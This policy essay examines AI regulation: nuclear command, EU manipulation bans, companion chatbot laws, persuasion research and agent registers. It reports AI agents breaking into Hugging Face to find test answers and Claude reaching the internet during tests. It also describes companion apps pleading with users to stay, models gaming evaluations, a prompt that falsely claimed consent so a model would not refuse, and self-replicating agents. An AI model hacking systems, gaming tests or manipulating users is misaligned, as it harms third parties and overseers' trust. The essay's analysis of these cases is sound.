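The number of actors is also small. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that nine countries have nuclear weapons. Those countries have little need for a model's advice on how to build them. A model would probably help most in a country that already has a civilian enrichment programme but few weapons engineers. That country's government could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no American classifier would screen its questions, but inspectors could still notice missing uranium.

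These advantages do not apply to "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. Hospitals and factories use suitable radioactive sources, so an attacker has many more places to look for them.

### Software in another state's command system

Inspection makes nuclear material comparatively easy to control, but it does almost nothing to control launch decisions. IAEA inspectors do not examine the command systems of nuclear-armed states. The United States and Russia used to check each other's missiles and bombers under treaties. The last of these, New START, covered things that an inspector or a satellite could count, rather than launch decisions, and it expired in February 2026.

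Inspectors cannot count software, because the host could remove an AI system before a visit and reinstall it afterward. No government would let a rival search its command software for AI, because the rival could also look for weaknesses. Even with a copy of a trained model, an inspector could not tell how it would behave in a crisis.

A state could perhaps show visitors a launch procedure that requires a person to act at every step, but not that there was no other way to launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to pass on a launch order if an attack killed its leaders. The Western public learned of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and outsiders still disagree about how much of it is automatic.

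The nuclear powers have not agreed on what they would verify either. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce human control. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law, which is true, though the objection is also convenient for Russia. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. States could start by agreeing on what an officer must be able to see before confirming a warning. Each state could adopt that rule for its own safety even if it could not check whether the others complied.

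For now, the pledges depend mainly on leaders' wish to keep the decision for themselves. That wish is probably strong, but other considerations may sometimes outweigh it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who accepted that argument might automate part of a retaliatory strike, or only claim to have done so, and a rival could not reliably tell which.

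## Manipulation: banning an effect that is hard to define

Manipulation roughly means influencing people's decisions by bypassing their judgement. Nobody has a test for it comparable to weighing uranium or checking a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences. The EU has nevertheless banned the most harmful cases since 2 February 2025, when Article 5 of the AI Act began to apply. Most other laws are narrower, and either require chatbots to disclose that they are machines or forbid particular ways of keeping users attached.

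### The elements of the EU ban

Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies to sell, supply or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect.
3. They do this by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
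4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The main aid to interpreting them is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding.

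A subliminal technique might be an image shown too briefly to notice. Background sound that makes users anxious could be a manipulative technique, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice uses a deceptive one. A system can break the ban even if nobody intended it to, for example by learning manipulative behavior from its training data. An ordinary factual error usually does not break the ban if the provider has warned users and taken precautions.

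The guidelines' test for distorted behaviour and impaired decisions draws on consumer law. An authority asks how an average member of the targeted group would probably react, and does not have to prove that anyone changed their mind. If the system tailors its messages to one person, the authority can consider that person instead.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injury or self-harm counts as significant, but bruises normally do not.

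Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Under this ban, an authority does not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, because anybody can be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) may still protect a lonely person.

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans partly because the fines are so high.

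Authorities have barely begun to use these powers. They could not enforce the ban until 2 August 2026, and in May many countries were still choosing who would do it, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The AI Office now enforces it for model developers' own chatbots and for AI built into very large online platforms, and national authorities enforce it for most other systems (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns agents that hacked other companies, not manipulation (Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026)). It is therefore still unclear how an authority would prove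 manipulation.

### A salesman, a companion and a smoker

Suppose Oskar, who is 58, asks a savings company's AI agent where to put his money. The agent tells him that a fund gained 11% last year and that most customers his age chose it. Both statements are true, but the agent does not mention that the fund lost 30% the year before or that he would pay a 6% fee to withdraw.

Every salesman selects his facts, and according to the guidelines, even accurate information can mislead, depending on how it is presented. Under them, lawful persuasion should include the information relevant to an informed decision, which surely covers the withdrawal fee. If Oskar puts his whole pension into the fund and loses a third of it, an authority would have a reasonable case. If an agent used the same method to sell him an overpriced vacuum cleaner, the harm would be too small for Article 5. EU consumer law has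 no such threshold and could still apply, so the AI Act adds little for most sales talk except larger fines.

In the second case, Lena says goodnight to her AI companion at eleven, and it answers that it will be lonely and begs her to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar tactics. In the paper's experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased users' activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

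The plea looks like a manipulative technique, and it changed what Lena did, but she lost only twenty minutes of sleep. Any harm comes from hundreds of such evenings. The European Commission accepts that harm can accumulate. Its examples include a banned companion that makes users emotionally dependent and may drive some to suicidal behaviour, and a permitted one whose human-like design makes it more engaging but is not likely to cause unhealthy dependency. It may not be clear for a year which kind Lena has. Even then, her provider could argue that she was depressed because of her divorce, which it had no way to foresee.

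The third case, which the guidelines discuss, is a health chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get smokers to quit. The smokers may feel stressed for a while, but their health improves, so under the guidelines there is no significant harm and no violation. The guidelines would, however, treat a fitness chatbot as banned if it pushed users to exercise without rest or water. Allowing the smoking chatbot follows from the text of Article 5, but it fits poorly with the ban's stated purpose of protecting people's autonomy, because a smoker who never agreed to subliminal messages has lost some autonomy even if his health improves. The simplest remedy would be to ask smokers for their consent first. The guidelines already treat informed consent as a sign of lawful persuasion when a language course uses subliminal techniques.

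In all three cases, the outcome depends much more on the harm than on the technique, which makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether its product is legal. Legislators have an easier job when they can describe the forbidden output itself. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent (*Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*). An official can recognise such an image without studying its effect on anyone.

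### Rules for AI companions

Some newer laws list specific tricks instead, so regulators don't have to show that a user was harmed. Washington's governor signed HB 2225 in March 2026, a week before Oregon enacted a similar law (Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). The Washington law forbids using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. These include simulated romance and emotional appeals to make minors talk longer or more often (Mondaq, *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law*), as well as requests for gifts or purchases that the companion presents as necessary to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *A view from DC*).

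From January, if Lena were 15 and lived in Seattle, her companion's plea would probably break this law, even if she slept well afterwards. At 34, she would get little more than reminders that she was talking to a machine. The law covers only systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship" and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service (National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026)).

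| Rule | What it does about attachment | Whom that part protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Requires disclosure and, every three hours, a reminder to take a break | Known minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | Forbid manipulative ways of prolonging use | Minors | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | Regulate services that offer continuous emotional interaction | Users of all ages, with extra rules for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
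| EU KIDS Act | Would forbid designs likely to create emotional dependency | Minors | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |

The American rules are spreading quickly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had companion chatbot laws by the middle of the year. The laws differ in strength, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that complying with California's law will not be enough in Washington or Oregon. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Victims can sue for their actual losses, which a court may triple, but a teenager who has lost only time and sleep may have trouble putting a dollar value on that loss.

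China goes further by treating dependency as a risk for adults too, an approach that an article on Just Security recommends to the United States. In April, five agencies issued measures that name emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the dangers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Providers are liable if they do not comply (Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the first draft would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in continuous emotional interaction (Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026)). That should exclude a bot that only books train tickets, but a general assistant that somebody confides in every night is a borderline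 case. The measures also require user identification (Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*), which helps to protect children but also links some very private conversations to users' identities.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act raises the problem of definition again. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that a companion is useful to a lonely teenager because it gives comfort, so providers would have to predict when comfort will turn into dependency. Another of the Act's rules is much easier to apply. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it, for example after the child has mentioned suicide. A tester could check this in two short conversations.

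### How persuasive are the models?

The largest experiment suggests that psychological tricks are not the main problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They asked participants how far they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation, and compared them with a control group.

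Tailoring arguments to the individual made a difference of less than one percentage point on average. Extra training for persuasiveness increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give the user plenty of facts and evidence. But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Over a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

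*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether this works in elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points among opposition voters. Shifts measured in a paid survey may not last until people vote, and outside an experiment few people would talk at length with a bot that argued against their candidate. But the models tested were much weaker than today's.

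Article 5 is poorly suited to these results. A stream of plausible facts is not subliminal, and it is deceptive only if the facts are false or misleading. Moving a million voters by three points each might decide a close election, but the guidelines require a significant effect on each individual, and no single voter has suffered much. Authorities would have to rely on election law instead.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) studied harmful influence more directly. Over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India talked to a model about public policy, money or health. When instructed to manipulate, the model did so and changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a regulator who counted tactics in the transcripts could miss the most effective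 conversations.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

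Over about four months, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. The researchers compared three versions:

- A generic version read only the post and wrote a reply.
- A personalised version also received the author's probable age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's Reddit history.
- A third version had extra training on comments that had won deltas in the past.

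The forum's rules required members to disclose AI-written comments, and none of these accounts did. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it. Their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Without that statement, the model might have refused.

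According to the researchers' draft, the personalised comments won a delta about 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the third version 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments. These figures do not establish that the AI was six times as persuasive as people. The human figure came from the forum's usual traffic, which includes short, careless replies, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. They also did not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented biographies. A rape survivor's testimony, for example, may persuade people because they think it is true. The small gap between the personalised and generic versions is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' results.

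The experiment came to light because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, after they had finished, not because anyone detected it. The moderators complained to the university and informed members on 26 April. Reddit called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened to sue. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team apologised and decided not to publish.

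According to the draft, no one in the forum, whose members enjoy finding weak points in arguments, had raised a concern that the comments might be AI-generated. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts, but others kept posting until the end. A group with worse intentions would not have written to the moderators, so the number of campaigns that platforms report is at best a minimum.

Article 5 took effect halfway through the experiment, but it probably would not have applied even if the team had worked in the EU, mainly because the ban requires significant harm. The false identities were plainly deceptive, but changing somebody's mind about an online debate topic does not harm them significantly. The Act's exemption for systems built solely for research might also have covered the team, although its exemption for research before a product reaches the market excludes testing in real-world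 conditions.

### Would disclosure have helped?

A duty to disclose avoids most of these questions, because an authority only has to show that a machine posed as a person. Since July 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, unless the bot's operator clearly discloses it. The Zurich accounts did neither, so they would have escaped this law too. The EU's rule is broader. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, whatever the topic.

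Compliance with disclosure laws is uncertain. In November 2026 Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on the companion site Character.ai whether they were human. One said yes, and a bot playing Oscar Wilde called itself "quite human, I assure you". The first answer is more worrying because probably nobody believes the other bot is Wilde, although a clear notice elsewhere on the screen might satisfy some of these laws.

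Disclosure also does less than its supporters hope. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy. Most people who saw a label naming an AI as the author believed it, but the message persuaded them as much as it did people who saw a different label or none. Lena also knows that her companion is a machine. A label would have taken away the false rape survivor's authority, which depended on readers believing he was human, but it does little to weaken a good argument or a plea from a machine she is fond of.

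### The free-speech objection

All these rules restrict speech to some degree. Critics argue that people have a right to hear arguments, including one-sided and emotional ones, and that officials should not decide which of them impair a citizen's judgement. A government could easily describe its opponents' most effective messages as manipulation. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about military medals, so even a deliberate lie may have some protection. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI election videos, partly because it threatened satire.

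Lamo and Calo (2019) point out in *Regulating Bot Speech* that under a bot disclosure rule, someone accused of being a bot may have to prove that she is human, and an anonymous critic could lose her anonymity by doing so.

The reply is that the law has always regulated deception and conduct that use words. Free speech doesn't protect fraud, or a person who poses as a doctor to sell pills. Courts are beginning to apply similar reasoning to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that case to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and to show lawmakers what they might prohibit.

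This reply works well for false identities and for hidden charges like Oskar's, and fairly well for designs that make it hard to leave, particularly when the user is a child. It is much weaker for a ban on the effect itself, because a manipulative speech can have an effect that looks just like a good speech's. The EU limits the danger by requiring significant harm. If an American state copied Article 5 word for word, a court might well find the law too vague.

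### Only the platform sees the conversation

Manipulating Lena requires only a conversation, with no supplier or exchange involved. Sometimes it leads to a payment that a bank can stop, as in a scam. But if it affects her vote, her friendships or her sleep, there is no later step that a business could refuse to carry out.

That leaves the service where the conversation takes place. The company that runs Lena's companion can see how often it pleads and what users do next. An identifier on the companion would not stop it from pleading, and neither would an entry in the EU's database, which most companies do not need.

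The EU is starting to use this position. On 31 August 2026 it made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of services that face stricter rules (BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026)). The largest platforms and search engines on that list must assess and reduce the risks created by their design, even if nobody has proved that a particular conversation harmed a particular person.

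Relying on the platform has two drawbacks. The company behind a companion app earns more when Lena stays up, so it has a reason not to look closely. Looking closely also means reading people's most intimate messages. The European Commission says that checks for misuse should not become general monitoring of the businesses that use a provider's system, and private users deserve at least as much protection.

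Outside testers could avoid much of this. They could open accounts, chat for a week, say goodbye a thousand times and count the pleas to stay, much as NIST plans to send mock orders to DNA suppliers. This would expose Lena's companion without anyone reading her messages, but it would miss a system that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends. The guidelines name such behaviour as a form of deception.

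Reddit could see the accounts but not the instructions behind them, while the companies whose models wrote some of the comments could see the instructions but couldn't tell that the claim of consent was false. The researchers also used Llama, Meta's open-weight model. If Lena ran her companion on a model like that at home, no company would be monitoring it.

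## Agents outside the register: the Hugging Face break-in and untraceable systems

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them, but for several days Hugging Face did not know whose they were.

### From the break-in to the lawsuit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets its users download, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It reported the break-in to the authorities and advised users to replace their access tokens.

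Hugging Face caught the intruders with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then had other AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The staff could reconstruct what the intruders had done, but could not identify who had sent them or which model they ran on.

That information came from OpenAI (2026), which announced on 21 July that the agents ran on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, and the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI says that its security team discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the break-in when the two companies made contact. OpenAI may have taken a week to notice, according to sources in a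 Reuters headline cited by Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*.

The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI found a few more such cases in other tests. It shut down the prototype, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face followed with a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the details of the hack to be made available for study.

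California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which makes it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

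No court has ruled on these claims yet. California did not need a register to bring them, because OpenAI had already said the agents were its own. But Bonta also complains that nobody outside the company knows the full extent of the problem, and a duty to report incidents would help with that.

### What a register, an identifier or an inventory would have changed

A register of models would probably not have included the more dangerous of the two before the break-in. In the design by McKernon and colleagues, developers register a model before they give the public access to it, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. A register would include such models only if developers had to register a model when they first ran it internally.

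A counterparty check would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face either. It works when an agent asks a business for something and the business can refuse, but an intruder uses somebody else's login. The agents did use some public services openly, such as sites for sharing code snippets. Those sites could have asked for an identifier, but they routinely serve anonymous people and have little reason to treat agents differently.

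An inventory could have helped more if OpenAI had kept it. A live list of every agent under test and the outside services each one was contacting might have revealed the problem days earlier. At Hugging Face, an inventory of the kind the Stop Rogue AI Act encourages would have flagged unknown agents on the network, but the company's monitoring software did that anyway.

An identifier would have helped most with tracing. If each agent's requests had carried a signed ID from OpenAI, Hugging Face could have written to the right company on the first day. But an agent that logs in with stolen credentials presents their owner's identity and has no reason to add its own. OpenAI could have had its network attach the ID automatically, which would have been more reliable but would have worked only for traffic that OpenAI knew about.

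An incident that Anthropic disclosed makes a stronger case for identifiers. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a case from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August and then reported to those affected. For seven months, they had either not noticed anything or not known whom to contact. An ID in their logs would have shown them whom to contact, but it would not have helped them notice the incident. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which suggests how hard it is even for a developer to find out what its agents have done.

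Revoking GPT-5.6 Sol's registration would have come too late, because Hugging Face had already stopped the agents by the time the public knew whose they were. It would also have punished every business that used the model. The possibility of losing a registration might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, but so might the possibility of a lawsuit like California's.

### When no company comes forward

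Hadfield and colleagues point out that future attacks may be harder to trace, because someone may send out agents and cover their tracks, or an agent may have no human principal.

An open-weight model on a private computer is the most familiar case. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the intruders might be running on one. If they had been, the model's developer would have had no logs and no customer to name, and a register entry for the model would have led investigators to a company that knew nothing about this copy. Investigators would have had to rely on the usual leads in computer crime, such as a rented server or a payment. Requiring companies that rent out AI chips to check their customers, as the US senators proposed in 2024, would add one more lead, but only if the attacker had rented the hardware.

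Banning unregistered private use would be a poor answer, because Hugging Face relied on it for its own defence. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the requests were blocked by the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. A reader of the disclosure commented that four small desktop AI computers are enough to run that model. A government could hardly find every such set-up, and most will be harmless. It makes more sense to regulate what an agent does when it interacts with other people's systems.

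When an agent runs in a country that has no register and ignores foreign courts, its trade is easier to block than its sabotage. If Kettleby had sold its falsely certified kettles from a server in such a country, a European bank could still have refused to open an account for it without a registration, and the marketplace could still have refused to list its shop. An agent that only breaks into computers needs neither an account nor a listing.

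Even for trade, businesses would have to decide which foreign registers to accept. Many shipowners register their ships in Panama or Liberia, wherever they themselves live, partly because it is cheap and the rules are convenient. This is one reason ports inspect foreign ships. An agent could change registers in minutes, so a bank would need to know whether the foreign register verifies the principal's name and will release it to a court.

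An agent's owner may also be unknown inside a company that is easy to find. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have unapproved agents at work, often without the directors' knowledge. Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the Stop Rogue AI Act, told Axios that "nobody can see them or verify who built them". Suppose an employee of a furniture chain sets up an agent to chase late payments and then leaves, and the agent later sends one customer's bank details to another. The customer whose details were sent needs only the chain's name to make a claim. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors ought to know about unapproved agents, so their ignorance would be a weak defence.

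The chain has the harder problem, since it has to find the agent before it can stop it. A public register would not help, because nobody registered the agent, but a network inventory like the hospital's would. This is the easiest of the difficult cases to manage, because the chain has every reason to find the agent and the right to switch it off.

An agent that copies itself is much harder to deal with. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry, so that they still work for agents that split, merge or make copies, and for agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. This is feasible when a company makes the copies on its own servers, but a copy made without permission might carry the original's ID, a stolen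 ID or no ID at all.

If the copies all used the original's ID, revoking it would cut off the original and every copy from businesses that check IDs. But the copies would still be running, and there might be no principal to order them to stop. The owner of the original could be liable, but paying damages would not shut down copies on other people's machines. Blycha and colleagues expect unregistered, self-replicating agents to produce "broad economic instability" if the law does not keep up. How bad things got would depend largely on how quickly the owners of the machines noticed what was running on them, so good computer security would probably help more than a register.

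### Do shopping agents have to identify themselves?

A business can check an agent's registration only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up, have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account.

Every browser identifies itself to websites with a short line of text called the user-agent string. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in this string, and to stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet allegedly did neither. PPC Land quotes Amazon's complaint that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so the assistant looked like a human customer. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string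 after Amazon blocked the assistant.

Amazon sued under federal and Californian laws against hacking, and in March 2026 a district judge issued an injunction against Comet's use of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August. Its opinion, published as FindLaw's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The federal law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorisation.
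2. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the customer's computer and send back instructions, but they never connect to Amazon.
4. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the customer, with the assistant's help.

The judges added that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals just for using the assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading. On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

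The ruling covers only the word "access" in two hacking laws, on the facts before the court, so it does not give agents a right to pass as people. The court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, objecting, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

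Amazon's spokesperson makes a reasonable general argument that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should operate openly and accept that some businesses do not want to take part. But Amazon also sells its own AI agents, and it can easily block other agents that identify themselves. If agents had to identify themselves and shops could refuse them without limit, the largest shops could decide which competitors' agents their customers may use. Warner's bill deals with this better because it would give agents a right of access in return for registering.

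The case also shows how much work it takes to detect agents that do not identify themselves. Amazon presented evidence that its employees had spent many hours on tools to detect and block Comet, even though Comet was a well-known product and Amazon knew who made it. A small company could not do the same for unknown agents. The user-agent string does not solve the problem by itself, because a program can put any text in it, and even a signed credential would not expose an agent that posed as a person.

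### Would only the law-abiding register?

The commonest objection to a register can be put in four steps:

1. Honest companies and users will register their agents, because the law tells them to.
2. Criminals will not, and an agent that nobody controls has nobody to register it.
3. The worst harm will come from the agents of criminals and from agents that nobody controls.
4. The register will therefore list mostly harmless agents and miss most of the dangerous ones.

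The first two steps are roughly right, though Comet suggests that even an ordinary company may not come forward if doing so would lose it customers. The third is more doubtful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-known companies in the world, which would certainly have registered if the law had required it. The same is true of Anthropic. A register can contain dangerous agents because a law-abiding company can lose control of what it builds. The objection will be stronger if criminals come to use agents as capable as those OpenAI was testing.

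Supporters of registration can also accept all four steps and still argue that the register is useful, because once honest agents are registered, banks, companies that rent out AI chips and online platforms can refuse unregistered ones. A criminal then has to do without these services or use a stolen or borrowed identity, which creates evidence and adds expense.

This works only if the agent needs something from a business that checks, and cannot get it by posing as a human customer. A fraudster's agent has to collect money somewhere, which exposes it to those checks, although cryptocurrency can let it avoid banks. The agents at Hugging Face were only looking for information, and OpenAI was already supplying their computing power. A register is therefore likely to work better against agents that try to make money than against agents that break into computer systems.

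### How many businesses have to check

The strength of the reply depends on how many businesses check. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a share *p* of businesses check the register and refuse unregistered agents. If an authority revokes the registration of Kettleby's shopkeeping agent, which depends on trade with many businesses, the agent loses roughly a share *p* of its trade. A thief's agent that needs only one server can ask ten companies chosen at random, and it fails only if all ten refuse, which has probability *p*¹⁰. If another thief's agent needs a server, a bank account and a shop listing, and can ask ten companies for each, the plan fails unless the agent gets all three. The probability of failure is then 1 − (1 − *p*¹⁰)³.

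| Share of businesses that check | Trade that Kettleby's agent loses | Chance that the first thief gets no server | Chance that the second thief's plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 72% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 94% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

If half of all businesses check, Kettleby loses half its trade, which could well ruin it, while the thieves are barely affected. A voluntary scheme like the August workshop's could therefore discipline ordinary companies long before it stopped a determined criminal.

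The table probably overstates how well the register would work. Thieves would soon learn from one another which companies do not check, so they would not choose at random. Software can also try far more than ten companies. If the first thief's agent tried a hundred, it would fail only 37% of the time, even if 99% of all companies checked.

Governments could make checks more effective by concentrating on services with few suppliers. Getting five large chip-rental companies to check is much easier than getting 50,000 shops to do so, and if every supplier of a service checks, a refused agent gains nothing by trying another. Governments could also require companies to report the agents they refuse, as certified US DNA suppliers will have to report flagged orders. If half of the server companies checked, half of the thieves would go to one of them first and be reported, even if the next company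 served them. Reports would therefore make a register useful even when coverage is so incomplete that refusals alone achieve almost nothing.

### Licence plates for drones

Hadfield and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, compare an agent's identifier to a licence plate. Drones are a better test of this idea than cars, because drones are cheap and their owners operate them remotely.

Since December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a register for drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Commercial operators register each drone. Hobbyists register once and put the same number on all their drones, much as an Estonian could use one code for several agents. A bystander cannot read a number on a drone 100 metres up, so the FAA added Remote ID, which it calls a digital licence plate. The drone broadcasts by radio an identifying number, its position, and the position of the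 pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but only officials can match the number to a name. The FAA began fully enforcing the rule in March 2024.

Officials were slow to use it. The US Government Accountability Office (2024), in *Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace*, found that police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was still building a system that would let them look up a drone's owner. A register of agents could easily be just as underused if legislators funded the database but not the staff to answer calls from hacked companies, including at night.

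The design works better against careless pilots than malicious ones. Manufacturers have to build the transmitter in, so a hobbyist who strays too close to an airport can be identified without having set anything up. Someone who assembles a drone from parts can leave the transmitter out. The US rule also does not require drones to sign their broadcasts, so a person with a cheap radio can fake broadcasts from drones that do not exist. Signed IDs for agents would prevent such fakes, but someone running an open-weight model at home could still leave the ID out.

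In the best-known drone case, reports of drones over the runway closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day in December 2018 and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Britain had no compulsory drone register until the following year. The police arrested a local couple, one of whom flew model aircraft, and released them without charge. They never found a culprit, and some people doubt there was a drone. A register would have given the police more hobbyists to question, but it probably would not have included the culprit, if there was one.

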